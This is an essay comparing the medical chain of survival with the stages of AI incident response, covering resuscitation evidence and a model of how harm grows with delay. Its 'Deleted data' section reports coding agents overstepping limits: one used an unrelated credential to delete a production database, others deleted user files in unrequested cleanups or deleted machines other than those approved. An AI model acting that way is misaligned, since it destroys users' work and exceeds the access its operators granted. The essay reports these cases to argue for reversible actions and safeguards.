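# The chain of survival applied to AI incident response

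## The chain of survival and the stages of AI incident response

The chain of survival is a sequence of actions that emergency medicine teaches for cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association's first version, from 1991, had four links: early access to emergency care, early cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), early defibrillation and early advanced care. Each link allows more time for the next one or makes it possible. AI incident response is the work that follows when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Responders usually detect the failure, contain it, notify others and remediate the cause, in that order. Comparing the two sequences is a way to examine which steps in an AI incident suffer most from delay, and whether the usual order puts those steps early enough.

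The comparison is an analogy between two literatures that developed separately. The medical chain has already been applied well beyond cardiac arrest. *International facets of the 'chain of survival'* (Schnaubelt, Monsieurs and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 publications and found versions for stroke, drowning, land mines, terror attacks, industrial incidents and anaesthesia equipment. None of the versions it names concerns computing.

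### Cardiac arrest and the four links

In cardiac arrest, a disturbance in the heart's electrical activity stops it from pumping blood. The pulse disappears, and the person collapses and loses consciousness almost at once. A heart attack, an inherited mutation, an electric shock or a blow to the chest can set off the disturbance, according to the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *The Chain of Survival from Sudden Cardiac Arrest*. The American Heart Association's *Updated CPR guidelines aim to save more lives* reports that about 350,000 people a year in the United States have a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and about 90% of them die. The median ambulance response in 2025 was 7.6 minutes in CARES, a US registry of cardiac arrests, so people nearby have to carry out the first links in the chain.

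Early access means that someone sees the collapse, recognizes it as an emergency and calls for help. The dispatcher sends a crew that has a defibrillator and can give advanced care. In many places the dispatcher also coaches the caller through chest compressions, so the second link, early CPR, can begin during the same call.

CPR consists of chest compressions, with or without breaths. It keeps some blood moving but rarely restarts the heart. LITFL's *Chain of Survival*, a teaching page for clinicians, says the purpose of CPR is "to buy time". According to *Emergency medical services and sudden cardiac arrest* (1993), an early review of the concept, CPR slows the process of dying, but its effect disappears within minutes, so defibrillation has to follow soon.

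Defibrillation is an electric shock that can end certain lethal heart rhythms. The best known is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. The 1993 review ranks the shock as the most effective intervention, nearly sufficient by itself in many sudden deaths. An automated external defibrillator lets an untrained bystander give the shock. The device reads the heart rhythm and allows a shock only if the rhythm requires one.

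Early advanced care is the treatment that paramedics and hospital staff give after the shock. Some patients do not regain a working heart rhythm or circulation, and staff continue treating them with drugs and equipment that bystanders do not have. For patients whose hearts have restarted, staff support breathing, steady the rhythm and watch for a relapse.

The links are therefore unequal, though the image of a chain rather hides this. Popular accounts, including the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's, add that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but a shock can sometimes be almost enough on its own to save the patient. *The Chainmail of Survival* (Schnaubelt, Greif and Monsieurs, 2023) similarly objects that the image suggests one broken link stops everything. It proposes chainmail instead, a mesh in which other links still hold when one is weak or missing. The same doubt applies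 to AI incidents, where it is unclear whether a very fast shutdown could make up for a late warning.

### Origin and later versions

The German anaesthetist Friedrich Wilhelm Ahnefeld and Peter Safar, a pioneer of modern CPR, proposed similar sequences before the phrase "chain of survival" existed. Mary Newman, who later co-founded the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation, described the chain of survival in a 1989 article in a journal for ambulance services and again in a 1990 editorial. Her chain had five links and began with early recognition. In 1991 Cummins and colleagues set out the concept in a statement for the American Heart Association, with the four links given above and no separate link for recognition. In the title of a 1998 article, Newman called early recognition "the unsung vital link". The association's later versions combine recognition and the call for help in the first link.

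Most of the other changes added links to the end of the chain. In 2010 the American Heart Association added a fifth link for care after the heart restarts, which then included cooling the patient's body. In 2020 it added a sixth, recovery, for the physical and emotional rehabilitation of survivors. By that time it was publishing separate chains for adults and children and for cardiac arrests inside and outside hospital. The American Heart Association (2025) merged these into one chain of six links: recognition and emergency activation, high-quality CPR, defibrillation, advanced resuscitation, post-cardiac arrest care, and recovery and survivorship.

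The European Resuscitation Council has used four links since it first published a chain of survival in 2005. The 2005 version ran from recognition and the call for help, through CPR and defibrillation, to advanced care. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 System Saving Lives* (Semeraro, Schnaubelt and colleagues, 2025) kept four links for clarity and consistency but rearranged their contents. According to the Council's *Chain of Survival*, the first link now covers prevention and fast recognition, the second CPR and defibrillation, the third specialised medical care, and the fourth long-term recovery. So even in medicine, where one step stops and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement.

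There is little evidence that the chain saves lives as a teaching device. In their 2024 review, Schnaubelt and colleagues found only three publications that examined its effect on any outcome. Two reported better survival after the fifth link was added, and one reported more bystander CPR after a French publicity campaign. The reviewers consider all three heavily biased because the gains may have come from simultaneous changes in treatment. Support for the order of the links comes from evidence on the separate links and on how fast each loses its value.

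### Who takes part in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or comes close to causing it. Four kinds of party matter. The developer is the organisation that builds the model. The deployer uses the model in a product or service, such as a bank that runs its customer helpline on another company's model. One company is often both, as when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public. The regulator is a public authority with legal powers over either of them. Affected third parties are other people and organisations that are harmed, such as a customer who acts on false advice or a company whose network an AI agent has entered without permission.

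Control and knowledge are spread unevenly among these parties. A developer that hosts its model can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, while a deployer can switch it off only in its own product. The developer's relation to its deployers is much like that of a cloud or security provider to its customers in ordinary computer security. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, point out that a provider may spot an attack sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all of them. They advise settling in the contract who may act on whose behalf, including whether the provider may deactivate a service to contain an incident. The customer who got the false advice has no such contract and may not know whom to call.

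### The stages and their names

Detection is the moment a person or monitor first picks up a sign of the failure. Recognition is the decision that the sign is an incident and that responders must act, and it can come long after detection. Nelson and colleagues make a similar distinction for computer security between an adverse event, which is any event with a negative consequence, and an incident. They note that it often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse event is an incident.

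Containment stops or limits continuing harm without yet repairing the cause. It ranges from light measures, such as blocking a known bad input, to rollback, which replaces a faulty model or configuration with an earlier version, to complete shutdown. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts containment before investigation and divides the response into three periods. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, switch on content filters and restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they widen those measures to catch variants of the same problem. Fixing the cause, for example by adjusting the model, takes days or weeks. Microsoft also wants staff to have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. These times are planning targets, and Microsoft gives no measurements of how much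 harm an hour's delay adds.

Notification can mean any of three kinds of message, each with different readers. A warning goes to people who can reduce the harm, such as victims, suppliers and other developers, and is the only one of the three that is much like calling an ambulance. A regulatory report goes to an authority because a law or code requires it, usually by a deadline. Public disclosure is a published account of the incident.

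Remediation means finding and repairing the cause, helping those harmed and preventing a repeat. Return to service is the decision to lift containment and run the system again. Microsoft explains why both are harder with AI than with ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a conventional fault to a line of code, patch it and replay the failure to check the patch. An AI model may answer the same question differently each time, so one clean run is weak evidence that a fix worked. The cause may be an interaction among training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's prompt, and investigators may never isolate a single defect. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of the response.

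### The cybersecurity cycle behind the stages

AI developers did not invent this order. It follows one that computer security teams have used for years, and the standard statement of it is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition had four phases:

1. Preparation.
2. Detection and analysis.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery.
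4. Post-incident activity, whose lessons feed back into preparation.

Eradication here means removing whatever the attacker left behind. The AI order keeps detection and containment under the same names, and its remediation and return to service stages cover most of the cycle's eradication, recovery and post-incident activity. The cycle has no separate phase for notification.

The 2025 revision, by Nelson and colleagues, dropped the circular life cycle. They explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a specialist team could usually finish the response within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that saves its lessons for the end learns them too late. The new model uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond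 and Recover make up the response itself. Improvement runs alongside all six, and staff should often share a lesson as soon as they find it. Nelson and colleagues also leave out detailed instructions, because they think techniques change too fast for a fixed document, and they advise organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best.

NIST's new model assigns reporting and notification to Detect, Respond and Recover as a group, so it does not support the idea that notification must wait until containment is complete. Notification comes third in the AI order by convention.

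Another gap between the cybersecurity cycle and AI is in what counts as an incident. NIST's definition requires a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a breach of law or security policy. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice may meet none of these criteria, and no intruder need be involved. Microsoft warns that such cases end up in generic categories, where responders lose sight of how serious they are. Work on playbooks better suited to AI is at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective things to develop. This is a small panel's judgement, but the high ranking suggests that its members think adequate playbooks are still lacking.

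### The two sequences side by side

The table pairs steps by function, regardless of order. The pairings are a starting hypothesis, and the evidence on how delay affects each step may overturn some of them.

| Function | Chain of survival | AI incident response |
|---|---|---|
| See that something is wrong and treat it as an emergency | Recognition, now part of the first link | Detection and recognition, first |
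| Bring in people who can do more | Call for help, first link | Warning, part of notification, third |
| Slow the harm | CPR, second link | Stopgap restriction, such as a filter or a limit on access; part of containment, second |
| End the dangerous state | Defibrillation, third link | Rollback or shutdown; also part of containment, second |
| Treat what remains | Advanced care, fourth link | Remediation, fourth |
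| Go back to normal life | Post-arrest care and recovery, added in 2010 and 2020 | Return to service, and continuing help for those harmed |
| Account for what happened | No link | Regulatory report and public disclosure, third |

The clearest mismatch is in the second row. A bystander calls first because they cannot do most of what the patient needs, and the call brings the rest of the chain. A developer that detects a fault in a model it hosts can already restrict the model or switch it off, so it loses little by containing the fault before calling anyone. Calling first looks right again when the finder is a deployer, an outside researcher or a victim, who may be unable to stop the harm without reaching the developer, or when the harm has spread to systems the developer does not control. The proper order may depend more on who finds the failure than on any general rule.

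CPR and a stopgap restriction both limit harm without fixing its cause, and the danger is that responders mistake either one for a cure. Microsoft, for example, treats lists of blocked inputs as tools for triage, not as lasting solutions. The benefit of CPR is gone in minutes, but a filter may work for weeks, or fail the same afternoon when a user rephrases the request.

The analogy is weaker for defibrillation. A shock aims to get the heart working again. A rollback resembles this because an earlier version of the model keeps serving users, but a shutdown simply stops the system. Medicine has no counterpart to a shutdown, because the failing heart belongs to the person in danger. In an AI incident, the model and the people in danger are usually separate, so a developer can switch off the model to protect the people it is harming. Everyone who was relying on the model for something else then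 loses access to it.

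## How timing and each link affect survival from cardiac arrest

The argument for the order of the chain of survival is based on studies of its separate links. Some researchers have recorded when each treatment began and related the delay to survival. Others have compared patients, or whole cities, with and without a treatment. The results agree fairly well on CPR and the electric shock. They conflict on advanced care, which is a warning about how misleading records of past emergencies can be.

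### The cost of each minute

A 1993 model from King County, Washington, puts a number on each minute of delay. The researchers chose 1,667 patients with a high likelihood of survival. All had underlying heart disease, were in ventricular fibrillation and had collapsed before an ambulance crew reached them. For each patient the researchers noted the minutes from collapse to CPR, to the first shock and to the start of advanced care. They then fitted a linear regression, a formula in which every minute of a given delay costs the same amount:

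survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to defibrillation) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

The 67 is the predicted survival rate, in percent, if all three treatments began at the moment of collapse. Each coefficient is the number of percentage points lost for each minute one treatment is delayed, with the timing of the other two unchanged. Without treatment, all three delays grow together and predicted survival falls by 5.5 points a minute.

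If a bystander starts CPR at 1 minute, the first shock comes at 7 minutes, and advanced care begins at 10, the formula gives a predicted survival of 67 − 2.3 − 7.7 − 21.0, or 36%. If CPR doesn't start until the crew arrives with the defibrillator at 7 minutes, the CPR term grows from 2.3 to 16.1 and predicted survival falls to about 22%. The crew does the same work at the same time in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the bystander's six minutes of chest compressions.

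The last three rows of this table start from the case without a bystander and bring one treatment forward by three minutes.

| Case | CPR (min) | First shock (min) | Advanced care (min) | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander starts CPR | 1 | 7 | 10 | 36.0% |
| No bystander CPR | 7 | 7 | 10 | 22.2% |
| CPR three minutes sooner | 4 | 7 | 10 | 29.1% |
| Shock three minutes sooner | 7 | 4 | 10 | 25.5% |
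| Advanced care three minutes sooner | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28.5% |

By these coefficients, a faster shock improves survival about half as much as faster CPR or faster advanced care. That is odd, because *Emergency medical services and sudden cardiac arrest*, published in the same year, ranked the shock above every other treatment. The discrepancy is a good reason not to read the coefficients as measures of how much each link matters.

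Because the formula is linear, it also predicts that survival with no treatment reaches zero shortly after 12 minutes and is negative from then on. Another weakness is that it treats the delays separately, so each minute without CPR lowers predicted survival by 2.3 percentage points whether the shock is 2 minutes away or 12. If the purpose of CPR is to extend the time in which a shock can work, the effect of delaying CPR should depend on when the shock comes.

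A later analysis dealt with both problems. It combined the King County patients with 205 from a city in the Southwest and used logistic regression, which always gives a probability between 0 and 1. In the resulting model, the effect of a delay in CPR depended on how long the patient waited for the shock. A simpler model that used only the times to CPR and to the shock, leaving out advanced care, predicted survival about as well as the fuller one.

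Other estimates of how fast survival falls are similar. Wik, Hansen and colleagues, in *Delaying Defibrillation to Give Basic Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation to Patients*, put the loss at 3% to 4% a minute with basic CPR and 6% to 10% without it. The King County formula gives a loss of 5.5 percentage points a minute before CPR begins and 3.2 after. The figures vary with the patients and the method, but CPR seems to roughly halve the rate of loss.

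### The three-phase model

Weisfeldt and Becker (2002), in *Resuscitation After Cardiac Arrest*, proposed that the most useful treatment changes as the minutes pass. A constant fall in survival per minute suggests instead that the same treatments remain the right ones throughout but work less well. They divided ventricular fibrillation into three phases.

The electrical phase lasts about four minutes, or four to five in some accounts, and the most important treatment during it is a prompt shock. Relias Media's *Maximizing Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review for clinicians, cites the benefits of using automated defibrillators during this phase in aeroplanes, airports and casinos.

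The circulatory phase runs from about the fourth minute to the tenth. By this phase, the heart has used up much of its energy quivering without pumping blood. Chest compressions push some blood through the heart muscle, which makes a shock more likely to work. A shock without compressions may do harm at this stage, according to *3-phase model of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR)*, a medical blog's summary of the model.

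The metabolic phase begins after about ten minutes, and shocks and CPR both lose their effect. Returning blood can injure tissue that has gone without it for so long and trigger the death of heart cells. The blog's summary suggests cooling the patient immediately after blood flow returns to limit this damage.

The phases matter for planning because different rescuers arrive in different ones. A bystander with a defibrillator nearby can act in the electrical phase. *Recent Advances in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation. Cardiocerebral Resuscitation* notes that ambulance crews most often arrive in the circulatory phase, which fits the median US ambulance response of 7.6 minutes. The review therefore recommends that rescuers who arrive within the first four or five minutes give a shock immediately, and that those who arrive later give chest compressions before the shock. For witnessed collapses,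 it also favours continuous chest compressions without mouth-to-mouth breaths.

The boundaries are approximate, and rescuers often do not know when the patient collapsed. Physiology alone also does not show whether a crew should delay a shock that it could give at once. In practice, rescuers need to give both treatments close together, which fits the European Resuscitation Council's current grouping of the two in a single link.

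### Early shocks in casinos and other public places

If a shock matters most in the first few minutes, survival should be far higher where a defibrillator is always close by. Valenzuela, Roe and colleagues (2000) studied such a setting in *Outcomes of rapid defibrillation by security officers after cardiac arrest in casinos*. Casino security officers learned to use automated defibrillators, which were stored close enough to allow a first shock within three minutes of a collapse. The officers were to give the shock first if they could, then CPR.

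They used the devices on 105 patients in ventricular fibrillation, and 56 of them (53%) survived to leave hospital. Someone had seen the collapse in 90 cases. In those, the first shock came an average of 4.4 minutes after the collapse, and the paramedics arrived after 9.8. Survival was 74% among patients shocked within three minutes and 49% among those who waited longer.

The casino patients with the fastest shocks survived far more often than the King County formula predicts. With advanced care at 9.8 minutes, the formula gives at most 46% survival, even if CPR and the shock both come at the instant of collapse. One plausible reason for the difference is that survival does not fall in a straight line. A very early shock may improve survival by much more than the formula's 1.1 percentage points per minute saved, as the three-phase model implies. The casino patients may also have been healthier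 than the King County patients, all of whom had heart disease.

The study had no comparison group, and how quickly officers reached each patient was not random. Patients who waited longer for a shock may have differed in other ways, such as where in the building they collapsed. The gap between 74% and 49% is therefore only suggestive evidence of how much three minutes matter.

*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004), a trial with a comparison group, supports the same conclusion. Volunteers at all sites learned CPR, and those at some sites also had defibrillators.

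Thirty patients survived to leave hospital after 128 arrests at the sites with defibrillators (23%), compared with 15 after 107 arrests at the sites with CPR alone (14%). Survivors in the two groups left hospital in similar condition, so the higher survival rate did not come with more disability among survivors.

Only two of the survivors in that trial had collapsed in residential complexes. Most cardiac arrests happen at home, so public defibrillators may save few lives across a city even if they are very effective for the patients they reach. Ian Stiell, an emergency physician in Ottawa, estimated in 2004 that the devices would help only about 15% of people who have a cardiac arrest.

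### Adding advanced care in Ontario

Stiell led the largest test of the fourth link, the Ontario Prehospital Advanced Life Support (OPALS) study. Advanced life support here means the care specially trained paramedics give at the scene, chiefly inserting a breathing tube and giving intravenous drugs. Ontario's health ministry wanted evidence that this worked before paying to expand the training. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *World's largest pre-hospital study suggests refocusing on the basics* (2004), earlier research had studied rapid defibrillation and advanced life support together, so nobody knew what each contributed.

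The OPALS study isolated the effect of advanced life support by adding it in cities that already had rapid defibrillation, then comparing outcomes before and after. The study took ten years and covered more than 10,000 patients in 17 urban centres with a combined population of 2.5 million. The research cost 2 million dollars, and training, equipment and the advanced programme cost another 15 million.

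The researchers also set minimum standards for the new service, which would make a poor result hard to blame on slow or unskilled paramedics. A city had to get a defibrillator to 90% of patients within 8 minutes and an advanced paramedic to 80% within 11, and its paramedics had to succeed in 90% of their attempts to place a breathing tube. Three of the original 20 centres missed the criteria and dropped out.

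More patients regained a circulation and more reached a hospital ward, but survival to hospital discharge did not improve significantly. Neurological outcomes did not improve either, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for clinicians. The programme would have looked like a success if judged only by whether hearts restarted.

In the same records, survival was strongly associated with the earlier links. The chance of surviving was 4.4 times as high if someone witnessed the collapse, 3.7 times as high if a bystander or first responder gave CPR, and 3.4 times as high where the region had a rapid defibrillation programme. These associations are weaker evidence than the study's main before-and-after comparison, and one of them, having a witness, is not a treatment. But they agree with the casino study and the public-access trial, and only 15% of Ontario's patients received bystander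 CPR. Stiell and his team concluded that training the public might save more lives than training more advanced paramedics.

OPALS does not rule out a benefit from advanced care. The researchers did not assign cities at random, and other changes in the cities over several years could have affected the result. They tested the effect of adding advanced care by paramedics before patients reached hospital, in places where a shock already came quickly, so the result does not apply to treatment inside the hospital. Stiell said that the training had value, and that early results from patients with breathing trouble and chest pain suggested it saved hundreds of lives a year.

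### Adrenaline and the condition of survivors

Adrenaline (epinephrine) is one of the drugs that advanced paramedics give. Doctors had used it for cardiac arrest despite doubts about its safety, and an international committee on resuscitation called for a placebo-controlled trial. That call led to *A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018), known as PARAMEDIC2. Paramedics in five British ambulance services gave adrenaline to 4,015 patients and salt water to 3,999, on top of standard care. Neither the patients nor the paramedics knew which treatment was given.

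After 30 days, 130 patients in the adrenaline group were alive (3.2%), compared with 94 in the placebo group (2.4%). That is about one extra survivor for every 110 patients given adrenaline, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial also measured how well survivors could function when they left hospital, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with 3 or less counted as favourable. 87 patients had a favourable outcome with adrenaline and 74 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Severe impairment was more common among survivors given adrenaline (39 of 126, or 31.0%) than among those given placebo (16 of 90, or 17.8%). The adrenaline group had 36 more survivors at discharge, and 23 more survivors with severe impairment.

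One possible explanation is that adrenaline restarts some hearts after the brain has gone too long without blood, but the trial did not test this. Its results show that survival alone does not fully measure a link's worth, and that whether adrenaline is worth giving depends partly on how one values survival with severe disability.

### Inferring a link's value from patient records

In the King County formula, survival falls by 2.1 percentage points for each minute that advanced care is delayed, but OPALS found no significant gain in survival from providing it. The results differ partly because the formula compares patients who got advanced care sooner with patients who got it later, while OPALS compared cities before and after they began offering it outside hospital.

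That cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a patient in a city without advanced paramedics gets CPR at 1 minute, a shock at 7, and advanced care only on reaching hospital at 25. The formula predicts a 4.5% chance of survival. If paramedics gave advanced care at 10 minutes instead, the prediction would rise to 36%. OPALS covered a broader range of patients than the King County cases, which had better prospects, so a gain that large should not be expected. But if the coefficient measured cause and effect, OPALS should have found some gain.

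The more likely problem is that the delays are correlated. A patient who lives near an ambulance station gets trained CPR, defibrillation and advanced care sooner. A regression can separate the effects of the three treatments only to the extent that their delays vary independently. Otherwise, it may attribute one treatment's benefit to another. This would also explain the formula's strangely low value for defibrillation, because the coefficient for advanced care may include some of the benefit of early defibrillation.

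More recent data have not settled the question. *Influence of advanced life support response time* analysed 4,278 cardiac arrests in Taipei between 2011 and 2015. Each extra minute before advanced care arrived was associated with a 7% lower chance of survival and a 9% lower chance of a good neurological outcome. This suggests that delay may matter, particularly in a city whose ambulance system differs from Ontario's. But as in King County, an advanced crew's response time may reflect other differences in how fast help came. OPALS is better evidence on the narrower question of whether adding advanced paramedics saves lives, because the researchers changed the service and observed the results.

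Records can also make a useful treatment look deadly. Adrenaline raised survival in PARAMEDIC2, which assigned the drug at random. *Association of prehospital advanced airway and epinephrine with survival* instead compared patients by how much treatment they received before hospital. Survival was 22.1% with basic life support alone, 13.2% when crews added an advanced airway, and 7.5% when they added adrenaline as well.

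The amount of treatment a patient receives is probably partly a sign of how badly the resuscitation is going. A patient whose heart restarts after the first shock needs no adrenaline, while crews keep adding treatments for a patient who does not respond. This can make the treatments look less effective than they are. Records of AI incidents carry the same risk, because developers are likely to do the most in response to the worst failures.

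So records of who got which treatment, and when, can mislead in either direction. Comparing fast with slow responses may make a late link look more effective than it is, because fast services tend to be fast at every link. The same link may look less effective than it is when treated patients are compared with untreated ones, because the sickest patients get the most treatment. A study can avoid both problems by changing one link and leaving the others alone, as OPALS and PARAMEDIC2 tried to do.

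### Unequal, late and missing links

Deakin (2018) concluded in the subtitle of *The chain of survival* that not all links are equal. Schnaubelt and colleagues describe his version of the chain as sizing each link by its relative contribution to survival. The evidence above supports him. In the public-access trial, sites without defibrillators had fewer survivors, but the earlier lack of advanced paramedics in Ontario's cities had led to no measurable loss of life.

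The right size for each link is harder to determine because it depends on the rest of the chain. CPR helps most when a shock will follow. Advanced care can help only patients who survive long enough to benefit, and it adds less when a shock has already worked. A city where defibrillation is slow might therefore rightly draw the chain differently from one where it is fast. The size of a link also depends on how many patients it can reach, as the public defibrillators show. CPR needs no equipment, so a family member can start it at home.

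Chicago had strong late links but weak early ones. In 1987 the city had 550 paramedics and 55 ambulances working around the clock. Paramedics attempted resuscitation on 3,221 people that year, and 2% survived to leave hospital. Survival was better when someone saw the collapse, when a bystander gave CPR and when treatment came sooner. The 2% includes patients whose hearts had no rhythm that a shock could treat, so it is not directly comparable with the 53% in the casinos. Still, a large force of paramedics could not make up for the weak early links. *Emergency medical services and sudden cardiac arrest* put long-term survival as high as 30% for patients who collapsed in ventricular fibrillation in front of a witness and received early CPR, rapid defibrillation and early advanced care.

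Recovery, the final link, is less urgent than CPR. A few minutes' delay in CPR can be fatal, but most survivors would not die from a week's delay in rehabilitation. They can need help for years, though, and a count of patients who left hospital alive does not measure that need. Resuscitation Council UK's *The Weakest Link* reports cognitive impairment in about half of survivors, physical limitations in 40% and fatigue in 29%. Up to a quarter of the relatives and friends who support them report long-term psychological distress.

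## How harm from an AI failure grows with time

A simple model can show what delay might cost in an AI incident. Total harm is any immediate, irreversible loss plus the harm that builds up until responders contain the failure:

total harm = L + ∫ h(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

L is the immediate loss, h(t) is the rate of harm t hours after the failure begins, and T is the number of hours until effective containment. The integral adds up the harm over those T hours. T is the sum of three delays: from the start of the failure to detection, from detection to recognition, and from recognition to effective containment. The last delay ends only when the harm stops, so a filter that users get around within the hour does not end it.

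The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates from real incidents.

### Steady and growing harm

Suppose a faulty chatbot gives 10,000 bad answers an hour until someone takes it offline. If detection takes five hours, recognition two and containment one, it gives 80,000 bad answers. Saving an hour at any stage prevents 10,000 of them, so halving the detection time prevents 25,000, while halving the containment time prevents 5,000. Microsoft's 60-minute containment target starts when staff declare an incident, so a team could meet it here even though the chatbot had already been giving bad answers for seven hours.

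A service outage that lasts twice as long does roughly twice the damage, although the number of failed requests varies from minute to minute. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other products twice on 25 July 2026, for about 51 minutes and then 34.

Other failures get worse as they spread. Suppose a failure causes 1,000 harmful events an hour at first, and the rate doubles every two hours. The total after T hours is 1,000 × (2 / ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1). The table compares this total with the steady chatbot's.

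| Hours until containment | Steady: 10,000 an hour | Growing: 1,000 an hour at first, doubling every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 8,700 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 20,200 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 43,300 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 89,400 |
| 12 | 120,000 | 181,800 |

In the growing case, the first hour costs about 1,200 events and the eighth about 13,500. It is tempting to conclude that containment, the last stage, is the most urgent one. But an hour saved in detection also brings containment forward by an hour, so it removes the same expensive final hour. The total depends only on the sum of the three delays. What growth changes is how much a saved hour is worth: about 13,500 events if the response takes 8 hours, and 54,100 if it takes 12. (This assumes that time saved early really does end the incident sooner. It may not if the only engineer with access is asleep until morning.)

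Slowing the growth also helps a great deal, even without full containment. If a stopgap lengthened the doubling time from two hours to four from the start, the 12-hour total would fall from 181,800 to about 40,400.

Harm cannot keep doubling forever, because it eventually reaches most of the people or systems it can affect. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example of how harm might spread before then. An attacker corrupts a source that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the corrupted information, which puts stress on neighbouring systems and delays containment. The example shows how harm could grow, but it gives no basis for a doubling time of two hours or any other figure.

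### Deleted data

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation, and the backups seemed to disappear along with the database.

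Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was far too late to stop the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

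Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the command had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

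Almost no data was apparently lost for good, although the loss looks purely immediate. Most of the harm came from the days without the data. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds, but a faster recovery would have spared the rental firms much of that weekend's work. For harm of this kind, T has to run until the data is restored.

Similar reports followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three of them. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said the model finished his task correctly, then deleted files from his home directory in a cleanup he had not asked for.

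OpenAI confirmed a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most happened when users gave the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and said it was adding safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

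OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the release. In an internal case that Ticong also describes, a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, chose three others and deleted work on those. The user objected, possibly too late to save some of it. When a loss can happen this fast, testing may provide the last usable warning.

Even an "immediate" loss takes some time. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at an even pace, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of them, but after two minutes none would have been left. An automatic monitor might act in time, but a person probably would not.

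Backups limit permanent loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. Lemos had made one by hand an hour before the deletion, according to the Chinese news report *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). Kudish also recovered from backups. PocketOS faced a three-month gap in its records until Railway found the data. Other victims may be less lucky. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes the loss of months of work on a finished series.

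Another protection is to delay when a deletion becomes final. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS incident, announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo a deletion requested by a program. Deletions made by hand in Railway's dashboard already had the same delay. Customers don't have to react faster, because they have two days to notice a mistake instead of nine seconds.

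*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested a similar idea on a file system. Its system holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots so the agent can undo its own mistakes. The agent corrected itself in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review every change before it became final. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less often than the baseline and had the same success rate. This small test suggests that making actions reversible need not make an agent much less useful.

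### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, every download is a complete copy that works without the developer's servers.

A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Taking down the original file prevents new downloads from that page, but existing copies remain, and the people who hold them can upload them elsewhere. The developer may not know who those people are. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it means finding the people who break it. Users can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover.

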